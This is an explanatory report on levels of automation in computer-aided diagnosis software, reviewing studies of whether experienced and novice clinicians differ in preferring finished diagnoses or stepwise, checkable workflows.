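# Automation levels in computer-aided diagnosis and how clinicians' experience changes what they want from it

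## What can be automated in a diagnosis, and what is left to the clinician?

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) is software that analyses patient data, often images, and offers findings or a diagnosis to a clinician. For example, it may mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist, or give an emergency doctor the name of a fracture and a proposed treatment. CAD products differ in accuracy, in how much of the diagnostic work they do, and in when the clinician becomes involved. Clinicians also differ in what they want from CAD. In one reported pattern, less experienced users prefer a finished answer, while experts prefer to go through the case in steps that they can check and correct. Testing this pattern requires clear definitions of "step", "automation" and "expert", because researchers use each word in several senses.

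In its guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, sorts the software by what it does. Detection software only directs the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal. Diagnosis software adds an assessment, such as how likely disease is, which disease it is, how severe it is or what to do about it. The FDA's example is a program that marks lung nodules on a CT scan and gives each one a probability of cancer. Triage software removes some of the clinician's work, for instance by picking out normal scans that nobody then needs to read. A program that only measures a tumour the doctor has already found falls outside the detection category, although the whole diagnosis sometimes depends on a measurement.

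### From marks on mammograms to drafted reports

Researchers were already working on computer-aided diagnosis in the late 1950s. MYCIN, one of the earliest systems, appeared in the 1970s and used about 500 rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection. According to *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board*, the physician answered a series of short questions, and MYCIN returned a list of likely bacteria in order of probability rather than a single answer.

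The first commercially successful system was the ImageChecker M1000, which the FDA approved for screening mammography in 1998. *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023) describes how the machine scanned the film with a laser, then searched the scan for groups of at least three bright specks, which may be calcifications, and for larger masses with lines radiating from them. It took about six minutes to process the four views of a standard examination. US reimbursement for CAD began in 2002, and by 2012 about 83% of practices were using it.

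The results were disappointing, and two basic measures help to explain why. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive in people who have the disease, and specificity is the probability that it is negative in people who do not. If a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 mammograms, ten of which contain a cancer, it flags nine of the cancers but also 99 of the 990 healthy women, so eleven in every twelve flags are false. The commercial programs gave many more false alarms than that, with an average of one to two false prompts per case, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*. The paper also describes large registry studies that found no significant gain in diagnostic accuracy after CAD was introduced. Retson and Eghtedari cite a study in which radiologists found the marks easy to dismiss in up to 88% of cases.

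A developer can increase a program's sensitivity by lowering the threshold at which it flags a case, but this also tends to increase the false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which is called the ROC curve, and report the area under it (AUC). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The early mammography programs relied on image features that engineers designed by hand. Deep learning instead uses many-layered neural networks that learn their own features from labelled examples. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, these networks have significantly outperformed the older methods in computer vision since 2012. The range of tasks also grew when the FDA authorised QuantX in July 2017 for use on breast MRI, as the first program for characterising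 lesions that someone has already found. But according to *From X-Rays to AI*, QuantX was to serve as a second reader, and most of the CAD devices that the FDA has authorised support decisions and are not primary diagnostic tools.

Better technology has not pushed all CAD towards more automation. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program from the company DeepHealth, as Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The program runs on a foundation model, a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, but it still finds and marks suspicious areas, so it can fill the same role in a radiologist's day as a 1998 film scanner. Other new products automate more. In June, Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) that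 the company Aidoc had received this designation, which speeds up a review but does not permit sale, for software that turns a chest X-ray into preliminary report text. A competitor announced the same in November, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In Europe, the company Vara obtained certification in September for software that reports normal breast screens in 32 countries with no radiologist looking at them, according to a trade-news item, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

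### Four stages and ten levels

Researchers usually compare such products using a framework from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The framework, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the work a machine might take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. In radiology these correspond roughly to taking the image and collecting the history, finding and measuring abnormalities, settling on a diagnosis and treatment, and issuing the report or starting the treatment.

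The level of automation is how much of a given stage the software does without the user. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-point scale, which Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019), in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations*, trace back to earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
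| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Puts forward a single option |
| 5 | Carries that option out once the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Carries it out and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it |
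| 10 | Decides and acts without any reference to the person |

The scale's wording fits the decision and action stages best. For the two earlier stages, the scale works more as an analogy, ranging from the person doing the task to the machine doing it.

A system can rank high on the automation scale at one stage and low at another because the stages are separate tasks. The ImageChecker searched the film by itself, which is close to full automation of analysis, but left the decision to the radiologist. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) gives a similar example from data analysis: a program works at level 10 when it carries out a calculation the user has chosen, but at level 4 when it suggests one way of reading the result. One practical reason for such mixtures is that a false mark on a mammogram makes the radiologist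 look again, whereas a false "normal" in a report that no radiologist reads goes straight to the patient. But automating the early stages freely is also risky, since a mistake in the analysis carries over into every decision based on it.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. Pirwass, Glimm and colleagues (2025), in *Automatability and validity of methods for the quantification of intra-/Intermuscular adipose tissue*, reviewed 65 studies that measure fat in and between muscles on MRI, and graded the methods on their own scale. At level 1, a person guides and confirms every step. At level 2, the procedure is more automatic, but the user still confirms individual steps or does them by hand. At level 3, the user only makes adjustments and the final decision. At level 4, the software runs from start to finish on its own, whereas at level 4 on the scale of Parasuraman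 and colleagues it only makes a suggestion.

Mackeprang and colleagues report a deeper objection from Dekker and Woods, who argue that lists of levels treat automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over one step in a fixed workflow and everything else stays the same. In practice, the human's job changes. A radiologist who used to search an image now also has to judge marks on it, which takes a somewhat different skill. Parasuraman and colleagues make a similar point in their abstract, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The levels are useful for describing a design, but they do not predict how well a clinician will work with it.

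### One forearm, three designs

Suppose an eight-year-old has fallen on an outstretched arm, and the doctor on duty works in a small hospital without a children's specialist. The doctor has to decide from an X-ray whether a bone is broken, how far the broken parts have shifted, and whether a cast is enough or someone has to set the bone first. The size of the shift (the displacement) matters a great deal because a growing bone can straighten a small shift by itself but not a large one.

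Two of the three ways of supporting this doctor come from an experiment in *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025). The third is hypothetical, modelled on the step-by-step confirmation that Pirwass and colleagues describe.

In the finished-diagnosis design, the software names one diagnosis and one treatment and lists the factors that most influenced the result. Researchers call this "recommend and defend", and it is level 4 at the decision stage. For the doctor, the workflow is also fully automated, because the software goes from input to diagnosis and shows only the end result with its explanation. The doctor cannot change any of the steps in between.

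In the hypothesis-testing design, the doctor proposes a diagnosis, say a displaced fracture that needs setting, and the software gives feedback on it without making a recommendation. The doctor can then try "cast alone" and compare the feedback. De Vries and colleagues class this as level 3, though the fit is slightly loose because at level 3 of the original scale the computer, rather than the doctor, supplies the short list.

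In the confirmed-measurements design, the software first draws the fracture line on the image, and the doctor accepts or moves it. The software then draws the axis of each bone fragment and calculates the angle between the axes, and the doctor accepts or corrects these too. The software derives a diagnosis from these values only after the doctor has confirmed them.

| Design | Analysis of the image | Choice of diagnosis | What the doctor can change |
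|---|---|---|---|
| Finished diagnosis | Software | Software proposes one | The final answer |
| Hypothesis testing | Software | Doctor proposes, software comments | The hypothesis under test |
| Confirmed measurements | Software drafts, doctor confirms | Software proposes one | Each measurement, then the final answer |

Both alternatives to the finished diagnosis reduce automation, but at different stages. Hypothesis testing gives the doctor more of the decision, while the analysis stays as automated as before. Asking the doctor to confirm measurements reduces automation of the analysis but not of the decision, so the system can still give a single recommendation.

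The designs differ in how easily the doctor can notice a mistake by the software. Suppose it underestimates the displacement and so favours a cast for a bone that needs setting. With the finished diagnosis, the doctor sees "cast alone", with a small displacement among the reasons, and has to think of measuring it again. With hypothesis testing, the doctor may well try "needs setting", but the feedback rests on the same wrong number, so comparing hypotheses does not by itself expose the error. With confirmed measurements, the doctor sees the misplaced line on the image before there is any diagnosis, and moving it corrects everything that follows.

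That advantage depends on the doctor knowing where the line belongs. A doctor who does not know will probably click "accept", and may end up more confident than before. Ziadeh and Knoche call this risk customisation bias, in which users over-trust a result because they mistakenly believe it reflects their own knowledge or input.

### What "stepwise" can mean

Diagnosing in steps with a computer can mean several things. It can mean that the clinician can correct the software's intermediate results, as in the measurement design. It can also mean that the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the software's, or that the software shows nothing until the clinician asks for help.

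For the CAD programs of 1998, the FDA required users to interpret the images before seeing the program's marks, according to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*. The FDA's 2022 guidance on testing detection software with clinicians still distinguishes "second reader" devices, which show their output straight after a conventional reading, from "concurrent" devices, which make it available at any time during the interpretation. A clinician who uses a second-reader device and also writes down the first reading is following what this report calls a commit-first workflow.

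None of this requires the software to show its own steps. The doctor with the forearm X-ray could write "cast alone", press a button, and see a finished diagnosis from a completely opaque program. That program stays at level 4 on the ten-point scale, because the scale doesn't account for timing. Help on request is another separate feature. The doctor might judge the fracture unaided and ask the software only for the angle, or might ask for the full answer immediately.

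The arrangements also guard against different failures. Letting users correct intermediate results addresses errors in the steps of the software's analysis. Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's answer protects their judgement from its influence. Giving help only on request avoids unnecessary interruptions, though it does little for clinicians who are wrong but confident, since they have no reason to ask. Evidence that one arrangement works is therefore not evidence that the others do. The term "stepwise workflow" is best kept for arrangements in which the user sees, confirms or corrects intermediate results before the software or the user reaches a diagnosis.

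All of these can be human-in-the-loop designs, meaning that a person takes part in each case before anyone acts on the result. The term also covers a system that presents a finished diagnosis with an "accept" button, so it doesn't specify what the person contributes.

### Which experience counts

"Experienced" can also mean several things. Task expertise is skill at the particular diagnostic task, seniority is rank and years in the profession, and familiarity with the software is practice with this program, including knowledge of where it tends to fail. A chest radiologist with twenty-five years in the job may seldom see a child's forearm, while a junior doctor in a busy fracture clinic may see several a day and may be the expert on this task. Either could be using the program for the first time.

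Ziadeh and Knoche make a related division among users' knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, and they ask researchers to report each separately. Such distinctions matter because task expertise lets a doctor notice that a line is in the wrong place, while seniority might affect how free the doctor feels to disagree with the machine or how little patience the doctor has for extra clicks. Familiarity with the software can increase or decrease a doctor's reliance on it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, raises the possibility that an expert's initial mistrust turns into over-reliance as the software becomes routine. Medical students and practising physicians differ in both task expertise and seniority, so comparing them does not show which of the two caused a difference between the groups.

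### Following the software and overruling it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A clinician can act on a false suggestion, such as the cast for a bone that needs setting, or overlook something because the software did not mark it. The opposite failing is algorithmic aversion, in which a clinician distrusts the software and discards good advice. An override, in which a clinician replaces the software's result with their own, may be a sign of good judgement or aversion, depending on which result was correct.

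A doctor who avoids both failings shows appropriate reliance, accepting the software's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100. One doctor accepts all its answers. Another overrides it twelve times, correcting six of its ten mistakes but also replacing six right answers with wrong ones. Both doctors get 90 cases right, but only the second catches any of the software's errors. To detect this difference, a researcher has to score the cases the software got wrong separately from those it got right, and needs enough wrong ones for a reliable result. Such cases are rare when the software is accurate, so experimenters often add them deliberately.

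## Do novices prefer full automation and experts prefer steps?

Few studies have tested this pattern directly. In a direct test, clinicians who differ in skill at one diagnostic task would work through cases with two versions of a program, one more automated than the other, and then say which they would keep. Experts and novices should choose differently if the pattern holds. A shared preference for the version that gives a finished answer would be useful to designers but would count against the pattern.

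Ordinary usability testing rates a single design, so it can't show whether clinicians would prefer more automation or less. *From Pixels to Practice*, Ghyselinck's doctoral thesis on deep learning for endoscopy, describes a program that helps find lung tumours during bronchoscopy, an examination of the airways with a camera. The program shows the physician a probability, a graph of how that probability changes over time, and a coloured overlay on the image. Ten physicians from several centres rated only this design, and gave it a good score of 80.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

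### The Lübeck experiment

The closest thing to a direct test is the forearm-fracture experiment that de Vries and colleagues ran at the University of Lübeck. It compared the finished-diagnosis design with the hypothesis-testing design, and every participant used both in random order. The 11 experts were physicians and paediatricians, and the 10 novices were medical students with no paediatric specialisation.

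Four clinicians from a local hospital picked 12 real fractures from the hospital's database and scripted everything the software would show, including the markings on the X-rays, so neither design used a working AI. In three of the cases, they had the software miscalculate the displacement so that it favoured the wrong treatment.

Participants also rated how much automation they would like when diagnosing and treating children's fractures, on a scale from 1 to 6. The experts averaged 4.05 and the novices, who were students, averaged 4.40. The experts wanted less automation, as the pattern predicts, but the difference was only 0.35 points, and their average was still above the scale's midpoint of 3.5.

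De Vries and colleagues don't test this gap for significance, but the spreads they report are enough to do so. The standard deviation was 0.49 among the experts and 0.64 among the novices. Pooling the two gives

√[(10 × 0.49² + 9 × 0.64²) / 19] ≈ 0.57,

so the gap is about 0.6 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen novice would want more automation than a randomly chosen expert about two times in three.

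The standard error of the gap is 0.57 × √(1/11 + 1/10), or about 0.25, which gives a t-value (the gap divided by its standard error) of about 1.4. With 21 participants, the p-value is roughly 0.17, above the usual 5% threshold. If such experts and novices did not differ, about one experiment in six would still produce a gap at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from novices wanting 0.9 points more automation than experts to novices wanting 0.2 points less.

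An experiment of this size had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 42 people in each group. The result is therefore weak evidence for the pattern, and a gap of zero would have been equally weak evidence against it.

De Vries and colleagues collected the rating to describe their sample, and it measures general attitude to automation in this task rather than a choice between the two designs. A general liking for technology does not seem to explain the gap, because the experts and novices scored almost the same on a separate scale measuring it (3.36 and 3.28). But the experts were qualified doctors and the novices were students, so the gap could reflect seniority as easily as skill with fractures.

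### Performance and ratings after use

De Vries and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to find out whether reducing automation affects experts and novices differently. They measured how accurate participants' decisions were, both overall and when the advice was wrong, and how confident participants were. Participants also rated each design on how well they felt they could follow the system's processing of information, how trustworthy it seemed, and its "diagnosticity", meaning how far it helped them tell competing hypotheses apart.

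For each measure, they took the difference between a participant's scores with the two designs, and then compared the experts' average difference with the novices':

| Measure | Experts' difference | Novices' difference | p-value | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy under wrong advice | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Confidence | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
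| Awareness of processing | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Diagnosticity | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

None of the six comparisons was significant, and de Vries and colleagues rejected all their hypotheses. They describe the study as underpowered and so focus on effect sizes, three of which they class as medium.

De Vries and colleagues write in their abstract that "only novices tend to over-rely on lower automation", based on participants' accuracy when the advice was wrong. This claim rests on very little data. Participants worked on about four cases per design, and the advice was wrong in every third case, so each person probably saw one wrong recommendation per design. The novices' scores on this measure varied about twice as much as the experts', and a couple of students could have accounted for most of the novices' average.

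The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the differences. According to the methods section, each figure is the score with the finished diagnosis minus the score with hypothesis testing, so a positive number should mean a higher score with the finished diagnosis. The note under the results table gives the same subtraction but contradicts it by adding that positive values favour hypothesis testing. In the discussion, less automation reduces the experts' awareness of the system's processing, which is consistent with the subtraction, but in the abstract it increases their awareness.

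The direction of the subtraction determines which design each group rated higher. If the subtraction is right, the experts rated the finished diagnosis slightly higher on all three scales, while the students rated hypothesis testing higher for trustworthiness and diagnosticity. That would be the reverse of the reported pattern. If the note under the table is right, the same numbers tend to fit the reported pattern. The subtraction is more likely to be right because it fits both the methods and the discussion, but the paper does not give the separate scores for each design that would settle the question. The p-values are the same either way, because flipping every sign doesn't change the size of the gaps.

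In the one experiment that comes close to a direct test, the difference in general attitude favours the pattern and the ratings of the actual designs probably go against it, but neither result is significant. De Vries and colleagues conclude that designers should tailor the level of automation to users' expertise. That may be good advice, but their data don't support it. The experiment also didn't offer steps in the strict sense, since participants using the hypothesis-testing design could not correct the software's measurements.

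### Residents who did not want to watch

A study at RWTH Aachen University came closer to testing people's reactions to visible steps. It concerned BoneXpert, a program that estimates a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the left hand. Doctors use this estimate to follow hormonal disorders, among other things, and working it out manually can take a radiologist as long as 15 minutes. To make the analysis transparent and build trust, the program was designed to display intermediate results as it worked, such as outlines of the bones and their growing ends, in different styles and colours.

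Radiologists using BoneXpert found its intermediate results superfluous and distracting, according to *Spare the details*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. The seven participants had half an hour to assess as many hand X-rays as they could, using the program for a second opinion. They thought aloud while researchers recorded them, then filled in a detailed questionnaire. Several times during the sessions, participants wished the program would simply analyse the X-ray they had selected. The developer later produced a version that works in the background and shows no intermediate results.

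Thomas Deserno, one of the researchers, took this as evidence against the old idea that medical image processing should imitate the physician and make its computation transparent. He says in AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiologists prefer CAD with fewer clicks* that radiologists do not like having CAD results explained to them, at least if they have to interact further with the system to get the explanation.

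That qualification matters because the steps required a lot of clicking. The study compared two ways of getting images into the program: loading each one by hand from a temporary folder, or picking it from a queue. Both required users to click "analyze" repeatedly. Participants slightly preferred the queue, but neither version gave them a result without the display, so they could only imagine that alternative. Residents were also trying to get through as many X-rays as possible in half an hour, which gave them a reason to resent anything slow. The outlines also seem to have been for viewing only, and a doctor who has no use for watching a program draw a bone might still want to move the line when it is wrong.

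It is also unclear whether these users count as novices or experts. All seven came from the hospital's residency programme, so they were still training as specialists, and they had between one and four years of experience in paediatric radiology. Some descriptions of the study nevertheless call them experienced radiologists. Their wish for a finished answer fits the pattern if they count as novices but contradicts it if they count as experts. The study had no second group to compare them with, so its results can't show which is the case.

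A sample of seven people also gives an imprecise estimate, even when they all agree. If all seven disliked the display, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar residents who would dislike it would still extend down to 59%.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* later surveyed just under 100 radiologists who use BoneXpert in their work. Of these, 40% had never overruled the program, and only 9% had overruled it in more than 5% of cases. 97% valued that it eliminates variation between observers, 89% valued the time it saves, and between 70% and 83% valued other benefits, including being rid of a tedious task. These answers are evidence against the idea that qualified radiologists dislike full automation as such. However, the respondents were already using the product, and radiologists who wanted more control may never have taken it up.

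### Prefilled chest X-ray reports

A more recent experiment at Aachen's university hospital did compare two levels of experience. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) had eight readers report on the same 35 chest X-rays from intensive care in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In one session, the readers wrote free text. In another, they filled in a template by grading eight items, such as heart enlargement and fluid around each lung. In the third, an AI model had already filled in the template, and the readers could keep or change each entry. They were told that the model was a work in progress and might make mistakes.

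The four novices were two medical students and two residents, who averaged about seven months of clinical experience and 75 chest X-ray reports. The other four readers had about three and a half years of experience and had each reported about 4,500 chest X-rays. The groups differed greatly in task expertise, but the more experienced readers were also residents, and none had yet passed the specialist examination. The experiment therefore compares beginners with advanced trainees and doesn't include senior specialists, to whom the pattern should apply most strongly.

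The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Reporting mode | Agreement with the experts (kappa) | Average time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 seconds |
| Template prefilled by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds |

Overall, the readers preferred the prefilled template. The more experienced readers gained less from it. Their accuracy stayed about the same in all three modes, while the novices' accuracy improved the most. The novices were also significantly faster with the prefilled template than with the empty one, but the further time saving for the experienced readers was not significant (p = 0.125).

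The overall preference is weak evidence of whether readers want a finished answer or steps, because the prefilled template has features of both. The AI does the whole analysis before the reader begins, as in a fully automated workflow, but it presents separate findings that the reader can correct before submitting the report. An expert who likes to check each finding and a novice who likes to have the work done could both like the template. To tell these reasons apart, the researchers would have needed a fourth mode, with a finished AI report that readers could only accept or reject.

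The empty template takes readers through the image item by item without AI, and novices seem to have benefited from this. Khoobi and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes and found that the template shifted novices' gaze from the report to the X-ray, while experienced readers kept their focus on the X-ray in every mode. Novices also worked much faster with the template than with free text. Some structure can evidently suit beginners, so steps are not necessarily only for experts.

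With four people in each group, almost no difference in preference could have been statistically convincing. If all four experienced readers chose one of two designs and all four novices chose the other, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of 0.03. If one novice sided with the experienced readers, the p-value would rise to 0.14. Khoobi and colleagues set their threshold at 0.01, so even a complete split would not have been significant. The 35 X-rays per session make each reader's time and accuracy measurements more precise, but they do not add readers. The overall preference for the prefilled template therefore does not establish whether beginners and advanced trainees want different things.

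### Measuring, deciding and looking first

Preferences may depend on which part of the work the software takes over. Determining bone age is a tedious measurement task, while a diagnosis combines measurements with the patient's history and leads to treatment. In *Bridging perspectives*, an interview study of health professionals and AI experts, one AI expert gave tumour measurement as an example of a job that radiologists would like a tool to do entirely on its own, because it is hard and takes time. This is one person's account of what other people want, but it is consistent with the answers of BoneXpert's users.

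The health professionals in the same study disagreed about full automation in general. Two thought it could be acceptable in certain circumstances, one of them only if clinicians' feedback went into developing the software. Two others wanted clinicians to keep making the final decisions, and one of them argued, "If we cannot follow the logic, we cannot let it make the decision."

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, all the clinicians thought AI should contribute to diagnostic decisions, as long as clinicians kept the final say. Only 53% of the data scientists thought AI should have any role in these decisions. Some data scientists worried that it would threaten clinicians' professional identity, but the clinicians gave more weight to the possible benefits for patients.

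The critical-care clinicians wanted the final say, which is different from wanting steps. Their condition rules out software that acts without them, but it is compatible with nearly all the designs in dispute.

Preferences about timing also don't show whether radiologists prefer full automation or steps. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* reports a 92.5% probability that breast radiologists wanted the AI's marks to appear only after they had completed their own review of the images. They were also likely to choose tools that needed no customised workflow. A program that shows only a finished result, after the radiologist's review, would satisfy both preferences.

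These differences make it risky to infer the pattern by comparing separate studies. Suppose specialists in one study insist on control over a cancer diagnosis, while residents in another are glad to let software measure bone age. The difference in task, rather than experience, could explain the entire contrast, and the same specialists might be just as glad to let software measure bone age.

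## Why might experience change how much control a clinician wants?

Experts may want slightly less automation than novices, but the Lübeck experiment was too small to confirm it. If experience does change what clinicians want, designers need to know why. An expert who wants to see a program's steps because they are quick to check needs a different program from an expert who wants to see them because a patient may ask for the reasons behind a diagnosis.

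### Five explanations and their predictions

Experts may want more control over intermediate steps because they find mistakes in them faster. Suppose the software misplaces the fracture line on 10 of 100 X-rays. An expert takes 20 seconds to check each line and spots eight of the mistakes, while a novice takes a minute and spots two. The expert then spends about four minutes for every mistake found, and the novice spends 50. With these invented but plausible numbers, the novice has good reason to skip the checks. If so, preferences should depend on expertise in the task rather than seniority, and novices should want steps too once the software makes them easy to check. But an expert may also see at a glance that the final diagnosis is wrong, so checking steps is only worthwhile when an intermediate result is easier to check than the diagnosis itself.

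Experts and novices may also use advice for different purposes. An expert who has looked at the X-ray already has a diagnosis in mind and can use the software to test it, whereas a novice may need its answer to form one. If so, experts would want details mainly when the software disagrees with them, and novices would want the answer early.

Responsibility is another reason to want control. Consultants, unlike students, have to answer for the reports they sign. If responsibility explains the difference, a junior doctor alone on a night shift should want as much control as a consultant.

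Wanting to learn would work against the reported pattern, because students who will have to read X-rays unaided next year have a reason to want the steps even if they don't worry about losing skills they already have.

The task may also matter more than the clinician's experience. Both specialists and novices might gladly leave a tedious measurement to the software but make the diagnosis themselves.

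| Explanation | Who should want more control | What should change the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | People skilled at this particular task | Making intermediate results easier to check |
| Use of advice | People who already have a diagnosis in mind | Whether the software agrees with them |
| Responsibility | Whoever answers for the result | Who signs the report |
| Learning | Novices | Whether they will need the skill later |
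| Task | Anyone, for some tasks and not others | Moving from measurement to diagnosis |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Because the wish to learn and the effort of checking affect preferences in opposite directions, a small overall difference between novices and experts could be the result of two larger effects that nearly cancel out.

### When the software disagrees

The most detailed evidence on how physicians reason with advice comes from *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, in which Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues recorded 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians thinking aloud as they decided whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. The novices were medical students or doctors in their first year of clinical work, and the experienced physicians were radiologists with about nine years of practice.

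Each participant diagnosed three clear-cut cases. For one, they had only a CT scan. For the other two, they also had a table of lung measurements and a one-line recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers told them the recommendation was 90% accurate, but scripted it to be right in one case and wrong in the other. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

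Jussupow and colleagues found five patterns of decision-making:

| Pattern | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Finds that the advice matches a diagnosis already reached from the data, or builds the diagnosis on the advice itself |
| Belief conformity | Settles a disagreement by trusting either themselves or the software, without going back to the data |
| Self-justification | Rechecks only the data behind their own diagnosis |
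| System-justification | Looks for data that would explain the software's answer, and then either adopts it or dismisses it as a malfunction |
| Active consideration | Tests both their own reasoning and the software's answer against all the data |

The patterns differ in how physicians use two kinds of monitoring. In self-monitoring, physicians ask how sure they are and whether their conclusion follows from what they saw. In system-monitoring, they ask how reliable the software is and how it might have reached its answer. In belief conformity, physicians compare their general confidence in themselves with their general confidence in the software. In self-justification and system-justification, they return to the data but examine only one side. Only active consideration examines both sides of a disagreement, and it typically led to the right diagnosis. With the other patterns, the outcome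 depended on whether the favoured side was correct.

Most novices could form a hypothesis without the software. Of the 44 novices who saw the wrong advice in the main experiment, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis but only 24 gave it as their final answer, so at least 12 abandoned it. One of them recognised COPD, noticed that the software gave a different diagnosis, and tried to judge "how accurate the tool is" against her own accuracy. She said that in a clinic she would ask an expert, and then chose the software's answer. Half the participants who deferred to the software in this way would have liked a human expert's opinion. Some novices, most often students with little clinical experience, built their diagnosis on the advice from the start, but a lack of confidence seems to have been the more common problem.

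None of the experienced radiologists based a diagnosis on the software's advice. When the software wrongly contradicted them, they checked more than the novices did, as the explanation based on the effort of checking predicts. But they also more often ignored correct advice, or looked for a diagnosis that fit both their own view and the software's. When the advice was wrong, eight of the 12 were right, which was not significantly better than the novices' 24 out of 44.

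Some of the apparent effect of expertise may come from when participants saw the advice. All 47 novices in the main experiment saw it together with the scan and measurements. Eight of the 12 radiologists saw it only after the other data, as did a further group of 21 novices. Participants who saw the advice last based fewer diagnoses on it and ignored it much more often, whatever their experience.

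The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about clinicians' preference for seeing intermediate results. Participants could check the software's lung measurements, but many made little use of them when its advice contradicted their own diagnosis. Others used the measurements to invent a fault in the software. One novice decided that a single lung-density value had misled it, although that value was consistent with all the others. Physicians who explained advice away like this were more satisfied than those who actively considered both sides (average ratings of 4.13 and 3.58). Clinicians may like seeing intermediate results partly because these give them reasons to keep the diagnosis they already had.

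### Inspecting the AICare copilot

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed how much of the software's reasoning clinicians looked at when it was available. Like Jussupow and colleagues, they did not ask participants which design they would choose. Their system, AICare, predicts a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of preterm birth in a multiple pregnancy. It shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit, which test results influenced it most, a summary written by a language model, and a comparison with other patients. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five cases with AICare and five from ordinary records.

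Zhu and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians used AICare to organise their analysis, while seniors practised "adversarial verification", checking its logic for faults. In screen recordings of 12 participants, seniors hovered over points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results about four times as often. Both differences were statistically significant. They are consistent with the idea that experts check because checking takes them little effort, and with the idea that experts use software to test a diagnosis they already hold.

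However, the recordings included only three juniors, and the label is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as clinicians with up to five years' experience. Only one of the eight participants from the hospital in Xuzhou fits that definition, yet they count three juniors there in their analysis of accuracy. The other two are probably the hospital's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years' experience. All eight Xuzhou participants are among the 12 in the recordings, so the three juniors in the recordings would be the same people. If so, the comparison is between nine doctors and two nurses plus one resident, and the difference in behaviour could come from their jobs rather than their experience.

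Hovering also doesn't necessarily mean that a clinician is checking critically. Several clinicians complained that the risk chart was messy or overwhelming when it showed many indicators at once, and people may also hover over a chart because they can't read it.

The juniors rated AICare's four features as more useful than the seniors did, at 85 against 76 out of 100. One would expect the opposite if experts were the ones who valued seeing the reasoning. The gap could easily be chance (the reported averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.23), but its direction fits the learning explanation. It also fits a simpler explanation, that juniors may have liked the features because they saved effort, as participants reported a lower mental workload with AICare.

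Participants could only compare AICare with having no AI, so their ratings don't show whether they would have preferred a bare risk score. In early interviews with the developers, clinicians had rejected such scores because they didn't show how the disease had progressed. But the developers worked mainly with senior nephrologists and obstetricians, so it's unclear whether junior clinicians would have objected too.

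### A tool for seniors and a colleague for juniors

For *AI in medical diagnosis*, Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024) interviewed 17 dermatologists about diagnosing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Experience seemed to matter in a different way here. The dermatologists described three roles for AI. As a tool, it would use its processing power on well-defined tasks. As an assistant, it would learn the doctor's habits and prepare things without being asked. As a colleague, it would discuss a case, so a doctor could propose a diagnosis and find out whether it had a serious flaw.

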